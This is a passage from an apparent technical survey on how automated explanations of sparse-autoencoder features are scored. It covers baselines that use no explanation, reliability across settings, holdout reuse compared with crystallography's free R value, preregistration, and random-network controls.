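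Scores disagree in similar ways on real features. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, an explanation about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the marked verbs but could not tell which passages would activate the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which requires predicting the exact parts of the address where the feature is active. Over 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

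The main reason to prefer the simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, is that they cost less. By one estimate, fuzzing costs about 15% more than detection, and simulation at least six times as much. The simpler tests also agreed with people about as well as simulation did. When people rated how well 81 explanations fitted the text, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

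Some studies combine the answers differently, which changes the score that a useless explanation gets. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write out the formula that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench, which is the share of correct answers. With 4 active and 10 random passages, a scorer that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.71 could be worthless in this study but respectable in another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, take the harmonic mean of the two shares that balanced accuracy averages, and the same scorer would get 0.

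### Rare features and false alarms

A balanced test hides most of the false alarms for a rare feature, such as the earlier one that is active on one token in 100,000. A scorer that correctly labels 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.90. But in 10 million tokens of ordinary text, it would flag 90 of the 100 real activations and about a million inactive tokens, so only about 1 in 11,000 of the predicted activations would be real.

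The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events of any kind, is

precision = p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR]

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and p is how often the feature is active. TPR is the share of active tokens correctly predicted to be active, and FPR is the share of inactive tokens wrongly predicted to be active. For half of the predicted activations to be real in this example, FPR would have to be about 9 in a million. A test with 100 inactive passages is too small to distinguish that rate from one a hundred times higher.

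In passages of 32 tokens, the feature would be active in at most about one passage in 3,100, and half of the positive answers would be right if the scorer wrongly accepted fewer than about one inactive passage in 3,500. By a standard rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n trials, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The researcher would therefore need about 10,400 inactive passages without a false alarm to show that the scorer meets this limit. Paulo and colleagues put the price of detection at about 0.6 cents per 100 passages, so the test would cost about 60 cents for one feature and about $60,000 for a dictionary of 100,000. That is affordable for a feature that someone wants to use as an alarm, but not as a routine check on every feature.

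The score also depends on the choice of statistic. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" covers every picture that activates the neuron, so a test that uses only those pictures gives it a perfect score. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision, because every dog activates the neuron, but it misses the cat.

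Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks on the statistics used to score explanations. One randomly deletes half of a correct explanation's predictions, and the other adds wrong ones. A good statistic should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 statistics passed both, including correlation and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of active inputs found). But correlation failed when the test set mixed the strongest examples with random ones, as is usual in simulation.

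Balanced accuracy has the same weakness for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and a perfect explanation is changed so that it also flags an equal number of inactive tokens. Its precision would fall from 1 to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67, but its balanced accuracy on ordinary text would fall only to 0.999995.

### Scores available without the explanation

Even a high score on well-chosen passages may be weak evidence for the explanation if something else in the test items reveals the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such cues in four public scoring pipelines by writing simple rules that used neither the explanation nor the words of the passages. They relied only on how a program had built the items: where the tokens were, which were marked and which passage they belonged to.

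The clearest cue was in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations. Chen examined 1,001 tests of 500 randomly chosen features from GPT-2 Small. Each test had up to 20 active passages and five inactive ones. The program that built them used different procedures for the marks:

- In an active passage, it marked every token with at least 0.3 times the passage's highest activation.
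- In an inactive passage, it marked n tokens chosen by a random-number generator. The number n was the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up.

Because n also counts weakly active tokens, the inactive passages had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from n. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

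Chen gave the rule, but not the language models, the value of n, which comes from the activations. This gave the rule one advantage in the comparison. But a similar rule that doesn't use n scored 0.905. Under that rule, the answer is "yes" for every marked passage with fewer marks than the maximum in its test.

Chen had found the second rule after seeing the data, so it could itself have been overfitted. To check, Chen kept the rule unchanged, registered the test plan in advance and tested the rule on 500 other features. The rule scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 tests of features from Gemma-2-2B, a newer model, it scored 0.837 against 0.794, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a difference.

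Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction is convincing because a fixed version of the original program produced the same marks on every item and reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 tests used in the study.

The four pipelines differed in the cues they contained:

| Pipeline and test | Cue | Best simple rule shown | Language model on the same items |
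|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | Inactive passages have more marks | 0.969 with n, 0.905 without | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia passages, simulation | Activation usually peaks on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.478 |
| Current Delphi, fuzzing | Inactive passages always have a mark at one fixed position | 0.978 | Not reported |
| OpenAI, simulation | The file lists the five strongest passages first | 0.227 | 0.160 |
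| SAEBench, detection | No marks | None based on marks | Not reported |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the simulation scores are correlations. In the OpenAI row the language model is GPT-4, which did not have access to the order of the passages, so it could not have exploited this cue. But the row does show that a simulation score can be high without any skill at predicting individual tokens. Pooling tokens from several passages gives credit for knowing which passages are strong overall. Chen separates the two kinds of credit with the formula

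r = r(within) · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r(between) · η · η̂

where r(within) is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r(between) is the correlation of the averages themselves. The quantity η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. On the OpenAI neurons, giving every token in a passage that passage's true average would score 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. An explanation that correctly describes the kind of passage deserves some of this credit, but the pooled score does not show how much it earned that way.

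### Natural text and shuffled explanations

As a control, Chen built test items without the position and mark cues. The passages were 64-token pieces of ordinary web text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The test covered 49 features, nearly all with five active passages and five random ones. Always predicting the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003.

The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. With the real explanations, its average correlation was 0.331. Chen also shuffled the explanations, so that each feature was paired with one written for a different feature, and the correlation fell to 0.013. The real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. The gap was smaller with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

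This shows that explanations carry information about activations on natural text. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from predicting the right tokens within passages, not from recognising the passages with stronger activations. However, Jev's maker has not disclosed its design or training data, and all 49 features came from one dictionary for an old model.

Chen's results do not show that the language models used the cues. In one experiment, Chen gave the inactive passages marks copied from active ones, so counting marks was no better than guessing. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that produced the stored scores, fell by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, may have relied on position, because it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Such passages may also be harder to judge, though Llama's acceptance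 rate on them fell by only 4 points.

Chen also did not find that published rankings of features or dictionaries were wrong. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages than on natural text for 44 of the 49 features, but the two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A further experiment traced the higher scores to the shorter passages, not to the position of the peak. However, when Chen deliberately added a position cue, scores rose but the order of the features hardly changed, so the ranking test may have been too weak to detect a real reordering.

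### A baseline for each set of items

From these results Chen derives a rule for reporting scores. Let S be the best score that any of a set of simple rules, chosen in advance, achieves on the same test items without using the explanation. This is the explanation-free baseline. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

score with the real explanation > S

score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

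The scores stored on Neuronpedia fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below both 0.969 and 0.905. Jev's score on natural text passes. The best fixed position, picked with hindsight from all 64, scores 0.015 there, far below 0.331 and just above 0.013. But 0.013 and 0.015 are too close to distinguish with 49 features, so the second condition needs a margin for sampling error when the baseline is near zero.

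Crystallographers have a much simpler baseline, a fixed R value of about 0.59 for a random atomic model. The baseline for explanations depends on how a program cut and marked the passages, so researchers have to measure it again for each new set of items.

The two conditions detect different problems. Paulo and colleagues tested random explanations, which are similar to shuffled ones, and found a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, compared with about 0.75 for real explanations. If their scorer had been answering from the marks alone, the random explanations should have scored well too. When the scorer is a general-purpose language model, a large drop in score with shuffled explanations is therefore good evidence that the explanation matters, even if some simple rule scores higher.

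A baseline score obtained without explanations matters more when judging whether a score is high, and when someone has trained the scorer on the test items. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's passages would activate a feature. The network scored 0.526 with the explanations and 0.438 when both training and testing left them out, so it could get most of its score from the passages alone.

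It is better still to remove the cues. Chen proves that no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

½ (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between active and inactive passages in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. For example, if 90% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones have fewer than three marks, TV is at least 0.8 and a rule can reach at least 0.9. If marks follow the same pattern in both groups, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. Chen recommends marking inactive passages in this way, cutting passages at random positions, and reporting the within-passage part of simulation scores.

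### Sensitivity to the settings and the language models

A score can pass both of Chen's conditions and still change when another researcher repeats the test with different settings. Besides the random draw of examples, van der Ben and colleagues varied the text collection, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, one at a time. The table gives the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, first for the language model Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B:

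| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Reliability values below 0.5 are conventionally considered poor, and values above 0.75 good. Simulation and detection scores change little when an explanation is reworded, and detection scores are also fairly stable when a different language model writes the explanation. All the scores become unreliable for individual features when new examples are drawn or the text collection changes. Fuzzing scores are unstable in every case, even when only the wording of the explanation changes.

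A low value can have causes other than noisy measurements. If all features were equally easy to explain, the share would be near zero even with perfect measurements, because there would be no lasting differences to find. Some features may also behave differently in different kinds of text. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other no more than chance would predict, which is a problem for anyone who selects features by their scores.

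The settings also mattered more than the design of the dictionary, which researchers often want to compare. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the text collection accounted for 50% and the type of autoencoder for 11%. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting a difference between dictionaries. They used one scorer, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

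Repeating the scoring on new draws would not have revealed the cues that Chen found. The same program builds the items each time, so a rule that counts marks would get similar scores on every draw. Comparing features requires stable scores, but cues like these can also make scores stable.

Replacing the explainer has a fairly small effect on average scores. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70b, and that both scored about as well as explanations written by a person. Changing the scorer can affect scores more. Smaller scorers gave lower fuzzing and detection scores, and Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama. In Chen's data, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.864 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.812 on the same items.

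When Chen ran Llama again on those items with different software, it scored 0.861. This change of 0.049 is larger than the 0.03 gap that Paulo and colleagues reported between dictionaries of 131,000 and 16,000 features. Small differences between studies therefore mean very little unless the studies used the same scorer and ran it in the same way.

Using the same model to write and score explanations may introduce another bias, since the model may favour its own. *DECODE* acknowledges this risk in its design, where Llama is the only scorer and also one of three explainers, but argues that yes-or-no questions reduce it. A more direct check would have two models each score their own and the other's explanations on the same passages. If each model gives its own explanations the higher score, self-preference is a likely cause.

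### Scoring features without explanations

A low score can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the feature has no recognisable pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test the feature directly, without an explanation. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model reads five passages. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the task is to find the one that does not activate it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

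Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the test, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

The language models Claude, Gemini Flash 2.0, QwQ 32b and Llama 3.1 70b also agreed well with each other, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.91. Llama 3.1 8b agreed less well with the other models, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.65. It found the intruder only 27% of the time, so it was probably too weak for the task.

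Intruder detection does not test any explanation, so it cannot replace the other scores, but it can help show why an explanation scores badly. If people easily find the intruder for the deadline feature but "references to legal deadlines" gets a low detection score, the examples share a pattern that the explanation has probably missed. If nobody can find the intruder, rewriting the explanation is unlikely to help.

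The intruder test may also need its own baseline that uses no explanation. Each passage has marked tokens. In the intruder, these are chosen at random, and their number is the average for the active passages, rounded down. Chen's audit did not include the intruder test, but a rule that picks the passage with the most scattered marks might do better than 20%.

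## Reading the gap and limiting reuse of the test set

A held-out score measures how well an explanation predicts new passages. To find out whether the explanation has overfitted, the researcher also needs to score it on the passages that the explainer read. The comparison is fair only if both sets contain the same kinds of passage. If the explainer read only the strongest examples and the held-out set includes weak activations, the held-out score may be lower even for an explanation that has not overfitted.

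### Four patterns of scores

The scores in this table are invented balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Pattern | Passages the explainer read | Held-out passages | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 0.92 | 0.90 | The explanation predicts new passages of this kind |
| High, then low | 0.92 | 0.65 | The explanation has overfitted |
| Low on both | 0.55 | 0.54 | The explanation predicts almost nothing |
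| Small gap, poor agreement | 0.72 | 0.70 | The explanation is partly right and leaves a lot out |

Only a high score followed by a low one signals overfitting. Crystallographers watch for the same sign during refinement. According to *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*, a free R value that rises while the ordinary R value falls may mean the model has the wrong parameters or the refinement strategy needs to change.

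The gap is hard to measure for a single explanation. Suppose an explanation is right on 70% of all passages, the explainer read 20 of them, and the researcher held back 200. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of about 0.11, so a gap of 0.10 is weak evidence of overfitting. Crystallographers can also compare the gap with the ratio that theory predicts, but this is impossible for explanations of features. Averaging over 100 features would cut the standard error to about 0.01, so it is much easier to show that a method of writing explanations tends to overfit than that one explanation has.

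Good scores on both the working and test sets do not prove that a model is right. The incorrect structures of MsbA, a bacterial transport protein, had suspiciously high free R values when the researchers refined a single model. When they fitted several copies of the model at once, the free R value fell to a level that was not unreasonable for such blurred data. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* reports that the corrected structures, refined as single models, sometimes had free R values similar to those of the incorrect structures refined with several copies. It attributes this to the combination of extra copies and non-crystallographic symmetry, which links test reflections to working ones. Shared templates could similarly let a wrong explanation score well on the test set.

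Low scores on both sets may come from a wrong sentence, a feature with no pattern, or a scorer too weak to apply a correct sentence. When the scores are mediocre and close together, as in the last row of the table, someone who looks only at the gap will miss the problem. Protein Data Bank entry 1zff, for example, had a small gap but poor R values.

Protein crystallography as a whole has a milder form of this problem. Holton, Classen and colleagues (2014) note that R and free R are rarely below 20%, although the measurement errors are much smaller. When they simulated diffraction data with realistic errors, R fell to 3.8% and free R to 5.5%. They concluded that the models are inadequate, which the gap between R and free R would not reveal.

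Knowing the best possible score helps in judging a mediocre one. *Two metrics for quantifying systematic errors in diffraction experiments* (Henn, 2025) compares actual scores with the best possible ones for 314 crystals of small molecules. In half of them, systematic errors had made a weighted version of the R value at least 3.31 times higher than the lowest possible value. Henn stresses that such a figure does not show where the error comes from, which could be the measurements, their stated uncertainties or the atomic model. For explanations, a researcher could estimate the best possible score by inventing a feature that follows a written rule exactly and giving the scorer that rule, so that any mistakes would come from the scorer.

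A gap can also be suspiciously small. The PDB_REDO project automatically re-refines structures from the Protein Data Bank. *PDB_REDO* (2009) notes that the recalculated free R value is too low if the depositors included the test set in the last rounds of refinement or deposited the wrong test set. *PDB_REDO* (2012) therefore treats a free R value as biased if it is below the ordinary R value or the gap is much smaller than expected. *Significant reduction in errors associated with nonbonded contacts in protein crystal structures* found several entries with a free R value below R, and accepted a structure for its tests only if free R exceeded R by at least 0.008. If an explanation does better on held-out passages than on those the explainer read, the researcher should check for copied text or easier test items.

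### The best of many explanations

A held-out score can be too high even if the explainer never saw the passages. This happens when a researcher scores several explanations on the same passages and keeps the best. Suppose the explainer writes 20 candidate sentences for the deadline feature. Each is right on 70% of passages in the long run, and the researcher compares them on 20 held-out passages. If the candidates' errors are independent, the expected score of the winner is approximately

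p + c √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of passages, and c depends on the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, c is 1.87. The square root is the standard error of one candidate's score, here 0.10, so the winner should score about 0.89. (This treats the scores as following a bell curve. An exact calculation gives 0.88.)

On 200 new passages, the winner's expected score returns to 0.70, with a standard error of 0.03. These passages can't provide another fair test if the researcher also uses them to choose a new explanation. If the researcher compares 20 new candidates of the same quality on them, the new winner will appear to reach about 0.76. Someone who sees 0.70 followed by 0.76 could easily believe that the explanation had improved.

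The expected score of the winner depends on both the number of candidates and the number of passages:

| Candidates, each with a true accuracy of 0.70 | 20 passages | 200 passages | 2,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Real candidates will probably make many of the same mistakes, especially if one explainer wrote them all. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the advantage halves, so the winner scores about 0.80 on 20 passages and 0.73 on 200. With a correlation of 1, all the candidates get the same score and choosing between them adds no bias. Whatever the correlation, the scores still depend on which passages are drawn, and an easy set of 20 would raise them all.

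Choosing the highest-scoring explanation is still worthwhile if some candidates are truly better than others. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the errors are again independent. A winner chosen on 20 passages would score about 0.91 and have a true accuracy of about 0.74. A winner chosen on 200 passages would score only 0.81, but its true accuracy would be higher, at about 0.78.

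### Choices guided by the free R value

Crystallographers face the same problem when they use the free R value to choose weights, restraints or the number of water molecules. With 500 test reflections and a free R value of 25%, the smaller of the standard deviations given by the two published formulas is 0.8 percentage points. If a crystallographer compared 20 equally good models with independent errors, the one with the lowest free R value would look about 1.5 points better than it was.

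In practice, the errors are strongly correlated, because the models share most of their atoms and are scored on the same test set. With a correlation of 0.95, the advantage would be only 0.3 points. This may be why using the test set for a few choices biases the free R value so little. Terwilliger (2007), a developer of crystallographic software, argued that the value stays essentially unbiased as long as it guides only a very few decisions, such as which kind of restraints to put on repeated copies of a molecule.

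The choice of test set can matter more. In a 2011 discussion on a crystallographers' mailing list, Nicholas Glykos reported that free R values for small structures differed by up to 4 percentage points between 5% test sets. His group refines the model with each available test set early on, then keeps the set whose free R value is closest to the average. Keeping the set with the lowest value would be another way of reporting the best of many results.

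Wang (2015), in *Estimation of the quality of refined protein crystal structures*, also confirms that R and free R are sensitive to how they are computed, and that researchers can manipulate both to make a model look better. The structures in the Protein Data Bank suggest that many researchers have lowered their R values by discarding high-resolution data. A test set drawn from the remaining data would not reveal the problem, because it lacks the same reflections. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could raise both scores by dropping passages with weak activations.

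Wang proposes a different measure of quality:

(reflections used in refinement / atoms other than hydrogen) / R

Suppose a model has 2,000 such atoms, 20,000 reflections and an R value of 0.20. Its score is 10/0.20, or 50. If cutting the data to 14,000 reflections lowers R to 0.17, the score drops to 7/0.17, or about 41, so Wang's measure discourages removing data. But it uses only the ordinary R value, so the score would still rise if a crystallographer added parameters that only fitted noise. The measure therefore cannot replace a test set.

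### Refining against all the data at the end

According to the Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *Free R factor* entry, it is common practice, particularly at high resolution, to stop monitoring free R once both R values have settled and to use all the reflections, including the test set, in the final rounds of refinement.

Pozharski (2011) defended this practice in the mailing-list discussion, arguing that the test reflections contain information and that using them can only make the model more accurate, even if only slightly. Jan Dohnalek agreed that the test set has no further role once the last changes to the model have passed the check.

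Nat Echols objected that nobody could then validate the deposited model. Anyone who later built on it would also be starting from a model already fitted to every reflection. Phil Jeffrey gave the example of a protein that forms nearly identical crystals with two different small molecules bound to it. Researchers normally use the same test reflections for both crystals. If they fitted the first model to all the data, the free R value of the second would start out too low, and they tend to refine such similar structures only briefly. Ethan Merritt thought that a reliable estimate of a model's error mattered more than a small gain in accuracy.

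The gain seems to be small. Phil Evans tried it on one finished structure and could "barely see any difference" in the coordinates. In a structure with data to 1.7 Å, Pozharski found that changing the test set moved the atoms by about 0.03 Å, compared with their estimated error of 0.06 Å. Craig Bingman suggested that the Protein Data Bank would ideally accept two models for each structure, one with a valid free R value and one refined against all the data.

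This practice is much riskier for explanations, because rewording one can change its meaning far more than a 0.03 Å shift changes a crystal structure. If the explainer is also given the held-out passages, it may replace "legal deadlines" with "deadlines of any kind". The new explanation may well be better, but it makes a different claim, so the old one's held-out score does not apply to it.

### A second test set

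Kleywegt proposed in 2007 that crystallographers keep a second test set unused, or "asleep", while they use the first to guide their choices. Pavel Afonine (2011) described a practical version that uses 5% of the reflections to guide choices and leaves another 5% untouched. He doubted there would be a clear-cut answer to whether this makes an important difference.

In the same exchange, Thomas Terwilliger listed four uses of the test set: showing whether a procedure overfits, choosing between very different procedures, calculating specific parameters, and finding the best overall set of parameters. He advised against the last because adjusting many parameters to minimise free R was unlikely to produce the best model. In 2007 he had accepted that a sleeping set would be useful for ranking a very large number of models, but suggested that ordinary R and the fit to the electron density might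 work just as well without using free R.

On a mailing list for Phenix software users, Krahn proposed settling the matter by experiment, with crystallographers making the same 5% and 5% split and comparing the two free R values throughout a structure determination. He had removed some badly placed water molecules from a model and seen free R rise more than R. Some programs include the test reflections in the maps used for building, and he suspected that these waters sat on peaks of noise from those reflections, though he had not checked this in detail.

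Some crystallographers believe that a used test set can become usable again. Oganesyan (2025), *free R in shells*, quotes a June 2025 exchange in which Robbie Joosten said he had tested this extensively. He found that after long refinement, the free R values from previously used reflections were not systematically lower than those from the original test set. He sets all the B factors to the same value, then runs at least 40 more cycles of refinement than usual. Tim Gruene, who takes the same view of R-complete, went further, saying that a crystallographer can safely build and refine against all the data and pick a test set only when a free R value is needed.

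Joosten gave no figures, but he was describing many tests, and the result is plausible. If the reflections left in the working set determine the positions of the atoms, refinement should lead to the same positions from any starting point. But refinement does not undo every decision. If a crystallographer added 20 waters because they lowered free R, the waters are still in the model after 40 more cycles. Jeffrey's concern about brief refinements also still applies.

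Crystallographers can refine a model until the old data no longer matter, but explanations have no equivalent procedure. A researcher can ask the explainer to start again without the old test passages, but the researcher still remembers that the explanation "legal deadlines" failed on the passage about the library book and may write a different prompt because of it.

### The reusable holdout

Computer scientists have studied how often an analyst can reuse a test set, which they call a holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show the danger of reuse with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined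 500 of them to predict the label. No method could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data, but the accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can study the training set freely, but each question about the holdout set goes through these steps:

1. The analyst submits something to average over examples, such as whether an explanation's prediction is right.
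2. The program computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the difference with a threshold to which it has added random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
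6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, an analyst whose explanation scored 0.90 on the training passages and 0.88 on the holdout passages would usually receive the answer 0.90. If the scores were 0.90 and 0.70, the analyst might receive 0.71 and use up one unit of the budget. The noise makes the answers almost independent of any single holdout example, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore cannot learn enough about chance patterns in the holdout set to fit them.

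Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average for up to m questions, as long as fewer than B of them involve overfitting. The number of holdout examples must be at least of the order of

[ln(m/β) / τ²] · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

Since m appears only inside logarithms, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The budget for overfitting can grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

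A small study would need a lot of data to get this guarantee. For 20 explanations, an allowed error of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of five, the constants in the proof require a holdout set of about 5.7 million independent passages. By a standard bound, testing each explanation on its own fresh set would give the same accuracy and confidence with about 335 passages per explanation, or 6,700 in all. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. Even so, interpretability researchers can usually collect fresh text more easily than they can protect a reused test set this way.

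Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simpler way to limit what the analyst learns, by returning only yes or no. After k such answers there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the chance of a misleading result on the next question grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Suppose an explanation must score 0.85 on 200 sealed passages to pass. An explanation with a true accuracy of 0.70 has at most about a 0.00012 chance of passing by luck. After five yes-or-no answers, the limit for the next such explanation is 0.004, and after ten it is 0.13.

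Stopping at the first pass is safer still, because every earlier answer must then have been "fail" and only one history is possible before each test. Over ten attempts, the total chance that an explanation with an accuracy of 0.70 passes is at most about 0.0012. This assumes the researcher sees only "fail", not the score or the passages that caused it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) develops a related method that returns only yes-or-no answers. It suggests that scientists form hypotheses on one set of data and use the protected set only to confirm them before publication.

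### A protocol for testing explanations

Preregistration means writing down the plan of a test before seeing its results. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers it too restrictive for most modern data analysis, because analysts choose each step in the light of the previous one. This is true of the search for an explanation, but the final test has only one step and is easy to specify in advance. A workable procedure would be:

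1. Divide the text by whole documents into an explaining set, a selection set and a sealed final set, with copies and shared templates removed.
2. Write explanations from the explaining set and compare them on the selection set as often as necessary. The best score on the selection set is likely to be too high, so it does not count as the result.
3. Preregister the exact wording of the chosen explanation, the scorer and its settings, the statistic, the passing score, and the comparisons with simple rules and shuffled explanations.
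4. Score the explanation once on the sealed set, and report the result whether or not it passes.
5. Record every look at held-out data, including the number of candidates, the passages used, and whether anyone saw scores or individual mistakes.
6. If the explanation changes, even by a word, draw a new sealed set from fresh text. The old one can join the selection set.

The record for the deadline feature might look like this, with a preregistered passing score of 0.85:

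| Explanation | Passages | Score | What the researcher does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20, "references to legal deadlines" | 200 for selection | 0.76 | Preregisters the final test |
| The same | 200 sealed | 0.70 | Reports the failure and reads the mistakes |
| "Deadlines with a date or a number" | The same 200, now for selection | 0.93 | Preregisters a new test |
| The same | 200 new, sealed | 0.91 | Reports the pass and both earlier results |

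The researcher reworded the explanation after reading its mistakes on the passages that gave the score of 0.93, so only the 0.91 is a fair test. For a rare feature, there may not be enough text for a second sealed set. The researcher can then keep the first one useful for longer by checking only whether each explanation passes, without reading the mistakes.

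## Comparing the result with random networks and rival explanations

An explanation that scores 0.91 on sealed passages is good at predicting when its feature is active, but the network may not have learned anything about deadlines, or whatever else the explanation mentions. For example, a feature might be active only on the word "papers". A language model converts each token into the same list of numbers, called its embedding, wherever the token occurs, so the explanation "the word 'papers'" could be right on every new passage, even if the network's weights were random numbers. Such an explanation has not overfitted, because the regularity it describes comes from the text and is also present in new text.

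Interpretability researchers, unlike most crystallographers, need to ask whether the structure they are trying to explain is there at all. They can answer this with a randomised control, in which they run the same analysis on a network, feature or label that they have deliberately scrambled.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights:

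- the ordinary trained network
- a network with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and spread as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the network as it stood before any training
- a control, in which the trained network received fresh random numbers in place of an embedding each time a token occurred, so that no word ever looked the same twice

They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and took the fuzzing tests. The score was the chance that the model ranked a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

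In the largest model, the scores of the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The control's test items came from the same program, so its low score suggests that the scorer was not simply getting the answers from the marks, as Chen's rules did.

The features were different, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained network the spread grew from the early layers to the late ones, but in the random networks it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. One feature of an untrained network was active on "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Only the trained network had features that were active on many different tokens and still had explanations that scored well.

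A little algebra shows why random networks have explainable features at all. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so a sparse autoencoder can still find z. Language input is sparse in this way because any particular word is rare. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both ideas in small artificial networks but left open which matters more.

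Scores do separate trained from random networks in some other settings. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the network's own dimensions, without a sparse autoencoder. The average score was 0.80 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for a random copy, with similar gaps for Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B.

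Heap and colleagues' result is about averages over many features, and it comes from one family of models and one explainer. Even so, it means that a high average score cannot count as evidence of learning until someone has computed the same average for a random network. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

### Dictionaries with random directions

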